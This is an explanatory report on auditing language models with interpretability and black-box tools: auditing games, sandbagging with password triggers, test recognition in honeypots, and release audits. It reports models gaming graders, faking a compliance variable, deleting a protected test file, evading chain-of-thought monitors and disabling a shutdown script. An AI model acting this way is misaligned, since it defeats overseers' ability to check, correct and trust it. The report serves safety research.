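A fluent description may come partly from the verbaliser rather than the activation. Gong and colleagues warn that a plausible description may not reflect the activation. They cite an experiment, *Faithful-Patchscopes*, in which familiar word associations overrode what the activation contained. Gurnee and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the autoencoders, also see a greater risk of made-up content in methods that produce free text.

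The way Anthropic trained its verbalisers adds to the concern. A verbaliser starts as a copy of a capable language model, so if an activation indicates only "Korean history", the verbaliser can add the name of a dynasty or a king from its own knowledge. It also learns its style from summaries in which Claude guessed another model's thoughts from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they deliberately wrote leading instructions for these summaries, and that the instructions introduced unknown biases.

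They accept that a verbaliser could in principle describe things that aren't in the activation. They speculate that it should be less able to draw extra conclusions because it sees a single activation rather than the whole text. They also argue that an unprompted remark is better evidence than an answer to a leading question.

The researchers' experiments partly support the verbaliser's descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, rebuilt activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model more often gave the odd number that the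 user had requested. That result is harder to explain as the edit simply making a particular word more likely, but the behaviour was brittle and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

The team also looked at whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. When the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, the descriptions mentioned tests less often, or no more often. But guesswork would produce the same result, because the rewritten prompts look less like tests. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested is a better check, because the prompts stay the same. The descriptions changed as predicted on all six evaluations. However, steering could also change the model's responses, which could give the verbaliser new clues.

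In a test designed to tempt Opus 4.6 into blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The descriptions of its activations should therefore have mentioned this suspicion, but they did not, even at tokens right next to these statements. A model may also hold information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so a description that mentions no problem is weak evidence that there is none.

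Better controls could help show whether a verbaliser is using the activation or guessing from the text. The simplest would give a second model the text up to the same token, without the activation, and ask it for the same kind of description. If both descriptions mention a suspicion of being tested, the verbaliser's adds little evidence. Researchers could also keep the text fixed and add a known concept to the activation, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they injected "lightning" and the model reported it. The verbaliser should mention the concept if it uses the activation, but miss it if it relies on the topic of the text.

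A third control would be to start the verbaliser from a copy of the target model made before the target was trained on the information being tested. In one audit experiment, the target had been trained on information about a fictional Oxford study, and the verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the study. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that trained model, so it could have produced the name without reading anything from the activations. Using an earlier copy may be practical, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their verbalisers transfer well between versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

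## Do these methods find hidden problems in blind tests?

A control can show that a verbaliser uses an activation, but not that its description helps anyone find a fault. Auditing games test directly whether people can find faults with such tools. A red team trains a model to have a flaw and conceal it. A blue team then gets the model and some tools, and has to work out what is wrong. Because the red team knows the flaw, the researchers can check the blue team's answer.

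A blind test measures usefulness better than a reconstruction score does, because a sparse autoencoder can score well and still have no feature for the flaw, or have one that nobody notices among thousands of others. Both count as failures in a blind test. Researchers can also give some investigators only black-box tools and see whether they do just as well. That comparison matters because, as Barez and colleagues write, it isn't clear that current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss.

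### Anthropic's 2025 game

The later games build on one that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. Amodei wrote that some of the successful teams "productively applied interpretability tools", but that the methods still needed scaling.

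The result is encouraging, but teams that used internal methods productively might have succeeded without them. Investigators with access to a model's training data might find a flaw by searching for documents about it, and investigators who can only send prompts might notice strange answers. Measuring how much internal methods helped would require many teams that differed only in their tools. That is hard to arrange with people, because they can't investigate the same flaw again once they know the answer. The game also included no flawless models, so it could not measure false alarms.

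Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, a black-box technique that did very well in later tests. Investigators have a chat model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The idea is that a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may not keep it in another role.

Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which uncovered the same model's hidden goal. Agents don't remember earlier attempts, so researchers can repeat a test as often as they like.

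### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

Developers use capability tests to help decide how many safeguards a model needs. A model could seem safer than it is if it deliberately did badly on these tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran a game on this problem with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. The blue team had to pick out the sandbagging models from a set of five (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

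The red team made two such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many tests unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its "password" was indenting the descriptions of its tools with two spaces instead of four. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the investigators and padded the third with layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

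The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and then another 80 in which training was allowed. These were its estimates of the chance that each model was underperforming:

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges, overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
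| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average 2.5. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated its percentages.

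Most of the early mistakes came from black-box methods. The team tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, to see which models would suddenly improve, but honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones. An AI agent that read the transcripts mistook Baobab's garbled explanations for deliberate errors. These methods had worked fairly well in a practice round, where the red team made little effort to hide anything.

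Linear probes did better in the first phase. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was instructed to be honest from its activations when it was instructed to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar clearly higher deception scores across many tests, and no other model scored high so consistently. But double negatives also raised the scores, and Maple's scores looked high because the team had compared them with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe failed the team's own checks, so the team rightly ignored it. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their correct warning about Cedar.

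The most successful method required no interpretation. The team trained each model except Yew, which it ran out of time for, on one correct answer from a stronger model, then measured how much the model's test score rose. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its mind about it. The team also ran out of time to try the method on Oak with the hacking challenges, where later analysis found that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points. The method also raised some honest models' scores, including Baobab's by 10 points on a hard science test. Training therefore removed underperformance more reliably than it identified which models had been underperforming.

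The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers applied an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B to Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusals, which might have made the team suspicious. But the most active feature for the original Llama model on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything. A blue team could easily have taken that as a sign of underperformance too. The researchers remained divided about how much the autoencoder would have helped.

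Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates because they had one blue team and ten models, including those from the practice round. They also banned the red team from training models to evade internal detectors. Even so, the Cedar result is the best evidence from these games that an internal method can detect a problem that extensive black-box testing misses.

### Getting models to reveal what they know

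Black-box methods did much better at extracting secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed instructions encoded in Base64 but wouldn't reveal them. The third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

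The researchers compared several ways of helping the auditor. The black-box methods included user persona sampling and prefilling. In prefilling, investigators write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Both methods need more access than most chat services offer, but neither reads activations. The internal methods included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

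When someone asked the models directly for their secrets, prefilling methods revealed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and the autoencoders also helped, though less, compared with showing the auditor only the question and the model's answer. Almost no method worked well on the secret word, partly because training had suppressed the English word so strongly. Prefilling worked notably better on this task when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

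Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal methods fell behind because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations don't contain it. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret to answer, internal information helped the auditor in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before it was trained on the secret, generally did not help, so the auditor was learning something from the trained model's activations.

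The task was easier than a real audit because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and, when the secret was gender, only had to choose between two answers. The researchers also acknowledge that a capable investigator might have found these secrets through a longer conversation.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest of these tests. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favouring Russia's interests or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or synthetic documents that described it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the tougher one penalised confessions directly. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

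The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 896 attempts per set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
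|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, with no user or assistant turns. The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all, which turned text completion from a useless tool into the best one.

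The agent also tried five internal tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession. Their value depended on how the researchers had trained the target. With the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the tougher training, they lowered the rate by nearly 4 points on both groups. These gains and losses almost cancel out across the 56 models. Honesty steering accounts for much of this weak result. Without it, the other four tools would average about 38–39%, still far below the best black-box tools.

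Black-box tools performed best overall, but no tool helped much on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the tougher training against confession. The average success rate for these models was 22.2%, and the best tool beat plain chat by only 2.1 points.

Internal tools helped in some cases. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the model discussed specific laws. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's entries about regulation and criticism of government gave the agent ideas for what to ask. But the agent succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two black-box tools, so it did not need the autoencoder even here.

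Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent was told there was something to find. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a model with no planted behaviour. Such false positives were the blue team's main problem in the UK game.

### Why a correct signal may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without the agent. They gave a language model each tool's output and the true behaviour, and asked whether the output was good evidence of that behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

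In two thirds of the attempts where text completion was available, the agent never called it. It also wasted prefills on words the target would probably have produced anyway.

Tools could also distract the agent. Honesty steering often made a model report faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated them. Agents that read the Petri transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts.

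Good evidence may not suggest the right explanation, because recognising that a clue fits a known answer is much easier than working out the answer from the clue. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were closely related to the cheating. But the agent asked general questions about coding and never checked for this kind of cheating.

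Part of the gap is an engineering problem. Adding a helper model raised the success rate of text completion by more than 20 points. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. They also had to filter the output of the autoencoders and activation oracles in several stages before an agent could use it.

The blue team had a different problem with Cedar. Its members had the correct warning and understood it, but they couldn't tell how far to trust it because they didn't know how often the probe would raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar honest model. To learn that rate, which a better interface would not have supplied, they would have needed tests on many models they already knew were honest.

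### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Blind tests need flaws that somebody already knows about, so researchers usually create them by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset). Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that such training can make the flaws unnaturally easy to find by examining the model's internals.

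They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

*δ = average(activation after fine-tuning − activation before)*

δ often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about, even though the text was unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers converted δ into tokens, they got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added δ to a model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

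Minder and colleagues then gave this information to an agent running on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models. With only five questions to the models, it got the broad purpose right for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no information about δ got it right for 39%. Taken alone, these results suggest that internal methods help a great deal.

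The trace probably appears because every example in the fine-tuning data shared a theme, so the model learned to represent that theme all the time. Undoing the change along δ made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the trace. When half the data was unrelated, the agent could no longer do well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

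Cywiński and colleagues had already run into this problem. In an earlier draft, their internal methods were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They then retrained the word and gender models with at least ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data. The less impressive results given above are for their final models.

The same effect may have influenced AuditBench. Internal tools helped on some of the models trained on documents, all of which described a single behaviour, but hardly helped on the models trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary chats. This fits Minder and colleagues' explanation. However, black-box tools also did best on the document-trained models, so narrow training seems to make flaws easier to find by any method.

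Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones. The UK red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, whereas a model that developed this behavior on its own might have to plan it in written reasoning that investigators could read. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that their models did not clearly represent the fact that they were underperforming, and that probes might work better on a model that did. However, they warn that a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals might resist the retraining that worked well on theirs.

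None of these studies tested internal methods against a concealed flaw that had arisen naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues did come across an unplanned fault in some of their models, which continued past the end of a reply and invented the user's next message. An AI system found this by reading 11,060 of the agent's transcripts, about a fifth of which contained the fault. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Black-box methods found this real fault, but it was in plain view in the transcripts and so was much easier to find than something a model had learned to hide.

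## How do developers use interpretability before releasing a model?

In a release audit, unlike an auditing game, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Even so, Anthropic has included evidence from inside its models in these audits since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes that audit as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first "white-box" audit of a frontier language model, meaning one that examines the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

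### Did Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

Sonnet 4.5 had done suspiciously well on honeypots, which are tests that give a model both a reason and an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model learned from company emails that a compliance scan could expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the evidence beforehand without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 did nothing harmful in any of 100 honeypot scenarios, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also said that the scenario looked like a test.

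The researchers looked for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. Discarding the responses that mentioned a test and scoring the rest would work only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

They first looked at what had changed during post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of one snapshot of the model, then compared each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model. On the misalignment tests, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have activated these features. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

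A second comparison used only the scores that two versions of the model gave to each possible next token:

*amplified score = new score + α(new score − old score)*

If a token's score rose from 2 to 3 between versions, setting α to 1 makes it 4. Text generated from the amplified scores exaggerates the differences between the versions. The amplified model's text described the scenarios as tests more often, including in one case where the real model's text had not.

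Neither comparison could establish that the suspicion affected the model's behaviour, so the researchers steered the model away from it. They steered against each of 14 vectors at every token position while the model worked. Ten of the vectors were autoencoder features, and the other four were each the difference between a pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

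All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the honeypots. Some also made it misbehave, though the effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
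| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

### What the random vectors ruled out

A strong enough push in any direction might make a model behave badly. To check this, Anthropic also steered Sonnet 4.5 with ten random autoencoder features, at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the model's talk of tests by less, and they produced no harmful actions in about 1,000 honeypot responses (100 prompts for each feature). An 8% rate of harmful actions from one of the chosen features is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but a 1% rate is a single response and means little by itself.

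The control matched some vectors more closely than others. The researchers gave all the autoencoder features the same length, but they left the prompt-pair vectors at different lengths and had no random prompt pairs to compare them with. They also chose steering strengths by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that did not garble the model's writing.

A vector could also represent more than its label suggests. If the direction for "this is a test" partly overlapped with one for ethical behaviour, removing it would weaken both. The researchers thought this unlikely because their prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct, but they could not rule it out. In the compliance example, the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when an unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios. The researchers thought the steering might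 simply have impaired its reasoning.

They also checked how much the features mattered without steering. They collected ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier snapshot, because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among those responses, the activations of four features predicted which were harmful only slightly better than chance. So suspicion of a test probably explains some of the model's good behaviour, but these features account for little of the variation between responses.

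Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained part of the improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Even with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 took harmful actions in the honeypots less often than Sonnet 4. The gap was much wider in the sabotage test, where Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. When the steered model did misbehave, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. These results give a rough idea of how much a set of tests might overstate a model's safety, but they come from a model with altered activations, which may not behave like an unaltered model that takes a situation to be real.

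### Was the simplest tool the best one?

Nanda (2025) used the case to argue for simple methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk summarised by the research organisation FAR.AI. He said that subtracting the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts had worked, and that ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. A prompt pair takes minutes to write, while an autoencoder needs its own training run, so a team under time pressure has good reason to start with the pair.

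The system card supports a weaker version of this claim. Ten of the 14 vectors came from the autoencoder. When the researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations, using 50 scenarios run by an AI auditor, two vectors stood out for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the difference between the fictional and real prompts, and the other was the autoencoder's feature for fake or suspicious content. The autoencoder therefore was not clearly worse for steering, but it had no clear advantage that would justify the extra resources it needs.

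The autoencoder was more useful earlier, when it picked out the features that had grown during training from a very large dictionary. Nanda also thinks autoencoders are better for exploring than for working with a known concept. However, the model had also mentioned tests more often in its output as training went on, so the discovery did not come from the autoencoder alone.

### From a first attempt to a standard chapter

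In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release, and its later cards largely follow this recommendation. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic repeated the steering experiment and monitored features to investigate cases where the model had deceived by leaving out information. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, Anthropic added activation oracles and attribution graphs to the practical tools.

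The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a much larger effort. Anthropic monitored features for deception, reward hacking, distress and other chosen concepts during the model's training, which it had not done at this scale before:

1. Take a regular sample of training transcripts, and record each feature's highest activation in each one.
2. Flag a transcript if that activation is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
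3. Have a Claude model sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception.
4. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

The third step has to handle many flagged transcripts. A top-1% threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so 20 unrelated features would together flag about 18% of them. The researchers present a few of the episodes they found, "out of many more", but give no count or false-alarm rate.

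In one episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to score its work. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and a feature for guilt was active while it emptied them instead. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed. It never trained the model directly on the features' activations, which might have made the monitoring less reliable.

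The researchers also investigated why early versions of the model sometimes took drastic actions users had not asked for. When asked to push some signed code, for example, the model tried to extract login tokens from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Turning this feature down reduced this behaviour, as expected, but turning it up did too, because the model then treated the action as dangerous and refused. In other settings, a moderate increase made the bad behaviour more common and a large one made it rarer. Engineers therefore cannot infer from a label such as "unsafe code" whether to turn a feature up or down, and they have to test each case.

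Finding out how training had caused such behaviour was harder still. The effect of a feature often changed during post-training, and the researchers struggled to trace changes in behaviour to particular features. They had some success with a plain text search of the training data for commands involved in the behaviour, which sometimes turned up examples that had rewarded it directly.

### Unspoken suspicion in later models

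Anthropic also measured how often Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested without saying so, by applying a verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns. In automated audits, 7.6% of turns contained some sign of suspicion, usually unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, the verbaliser's output indicated suspicion in only seven.

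That contrast suggests the method responds to something real, but the comparison favours the method because audit scenarios are more dramatic than most coding sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of suspicion could be more common in high-stakes work. The verbaliser's output may also be a guess based on the topic. The researchers built a probe for the same concept, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

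The tools also disagreed when the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no autoencoder feature for graders was active. The researchers trusted the verbaliser because it mentioned a grader so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to include such a feature. Their explanation is plausible, but with no independent way to check it, an auditor could explain away almost any disagreement by blaming one of the tools.

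The steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview had better controls than the original experiment. Its random vectors, like the test-awareness vectors, came from pairs of prompts, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Steering the model against test awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception or power-seeking. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes a similar result for the model in the title.

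In Claude Opus 4.7, released later in April, suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to the technology site allthings.how. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had asked to review the draft assessment, wrote that the work had been done under time pressure.

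By June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far. Anthropic also wrote that internal analyses indicated Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions broke the rules as it took them.

### Has an internal finding ever stopped a release?

The published record contains no clear example of interpretability changing a release decision. For Sonnet 4.5, evidence from the model's internals qualified the good test results but supported the decision to release. For Opus 4.7, such evidence raised a concern, and the release went ahead. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its summary of the risk largely on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. The new model was not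 more capable overall and had no new worrying traits. Evidence from the model's internals may have contributed to the judgement about traits, but it is one input among many.

Internal methods have had more influence on training, where Anthropic corrected some of the problems that its feature monitoring found. Methods can be less reliable for this use than for blocking a release, because a warning during training can save time even if such warnings are quite often wrong. Blocking a release requires evidence convincing enough to justify the delay.

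Time before release is also short. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test Mythos Preview before making it available to its own staff as an agent, according to hugobowne in *Section 4a*, a summary of the card. Teams from alignment, interpretability and security worked on about a dozen lines of inquiry at once. They found no coherent harmful goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which were found only when staff used the model under monitoring. The behavioural tests also missed these behaviours, so the failure was not specific to interpretability, but in the time available, internal methods did not catch what those tests had missed. Much of the card's detailed analysis also concerns early versions of the model, and the card warns that the final version may behave differently.

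*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique posted on LessWrong, questions how independent the checks are. It points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The white-box work has the same weakness. In the Mythos Preview audit, the verbaliser began as an earlier version of the model, and a Claude model decided which flagged transcripts were worth reading. The critique argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

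### Reading a model's reasoning is a separate method

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers run monitors over that text. People often discuss this chain-of-thought monitoring together with interpretability, but it examines the model's text rather than its activations. It takes few resources, and anyone with the transcript can do it, but a model may leave things out of its written reasoning.

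Reading a model's written reasoning is hard to improve on while that reasoning remains informative. The Sonnet 4.5 card includes a test in which the model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The model succeeded 1.5% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning and 43% of the time when the monitor could not. Written reasoning also revealed some of the best-known cases from the Mythos Preview audit. After accidentally seeing the answer to a task, the model wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so, but a person reading the text would also have concluded that the model was trying to avoid suspicion.

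Internal methods contributed more when the model wrote nothing incriminating. Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used them anyway, then added a variable to its code stating that it had not. It never mentioned being graded. The verbaliser's output described the added line as a trick to mislead a checker. A careful reviewer could have spotted the false statement in the code, so the verbaliser's contribution was a possible motive. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader had caused the behaviour.

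OpenAI has relied heavily on its models' written reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still concluded that it needs to develop auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Methods that examine a model's internals are an obvious candidate, though black-box methods such as retraining a model to expose underperformance would also qualify.

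Google DeepMind's interpretability team has taken a third approach. Apart from the probes Google deployed in Gemini, the work Nanda described is investigation rather than a fixed audit. His team looked through transcripts of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, found plenty of strange behaviour, and gave itself about two weeks to check whether an idea was worth pursuing. He did not mention any internal check that a Gemini model must pass before release. The team is also willing to go no further than a model's written reasoning when that answers the question, as it did when Gemini disabled a shutdown script, so a mandatory internal test is less likely to appeal to it.

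### Rules and outside access

It is unclear whether any law requires developers to look inside their models. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, which might get around oversight. Evidence from inside the model could be especially valuable for assessing that risk, but naming the risk does not require developers to use a particular method to assess it. Anthropic had voluntarily set a goal of getting useful information from interpretability beyond what behavioural tests provide, but retired it in October.

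Safety cases could give internal evidence a more definite role. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. For a language model, the argument might be that the model behaved well in tests, will behave the same way in use, and is therefore safe enough to release. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment bears directly on the second step, which behavioural tests alone can't establish if the model recognises them. A regulator or auditor who asked for a safety case would then have grounds to ask how the developer had checked that step, without prescribing a technique.

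An outsider could not repeat the check without the developer's help, because steering and feature monitoring require the model's activations, which Anthropic does not give its customers. Anyone who can send prompts to Sonnet 4.5 can still give it honeypots and count how often it mentions a test. The UK AI Security Institute did a related experiment by prompting the model, and found that its ability to recognise tests was not especially high compared with earlier models. This helped persuade Anthropic that training had made the model's suspicion of being tested more prominent and had not created a new ability.

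Repeating the whole audit would require an earlier training snapshot as well as the final weights, because the comparison that picked out the fake-content features used both. Researchers can try the same techniques on open models, which tests the techniques but not Anthropic's claims about Claude. A developer could keep its weights private by letting auditors run experiments on the developer's computers, with access to the snapshots and freedom to choose their own prompts, vectors and controls.

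## How much computing would routine use need?

A developer that examined the internals of every new model would need computing both to prepare the tools and to run them. Preparation happens once per model and involves recording its activations, training dictionaries on them and labelling the results. Running the tools, such as a probe on every token or a verbaliser on a sample of tokens, takes computing that grows with traffic. Probes need very little computing for either stage. Nearly all the large published figures are for sparse autoencoders, and they depend heavily on how complete a dictionary has to be.

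### What the open releases used

Google DeepMind has published the most detail. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B version. In each layer of the small models, they covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and the activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk.

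Training a single dictionary took little computing. Eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips could train one with 131,000 entries on a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. Training several dictionaries for every layer made the total large.

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) put its storage at about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much as its predecessor's, and the tools have over a trillion parameters in total. Tools that span layers, such as the cross-layer transcoders used in circuit tracing, are harder to scale because each layer's entries can write to every later layer. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly quadruples both the calculation and the number of parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The team used software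 that skips inactive entries, so the calculation grew only in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grew with the square of the number of layers, and the team had to split them across many chips. It trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

Companies have since applied the basic method to much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduced two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second this would have taken about a year, so the engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models efficiently, to copy out activations as it ran. A machine with eight graphics processors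 (GPUs) then processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten such machines finished in six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

This is strong evidence that recording is an engineering problem that a small company can solve. But 3 billion tokens from one layer is far less data than Google DeepMind collected from models a hundredth of the size.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that makes the Qwen models, covers every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its autoencoders have fairly small dictionaries, with 32,000 to 128,000 entries per layer, and the team reports that nearly all of them had a negligible number of dead entries or none.

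### A worked example

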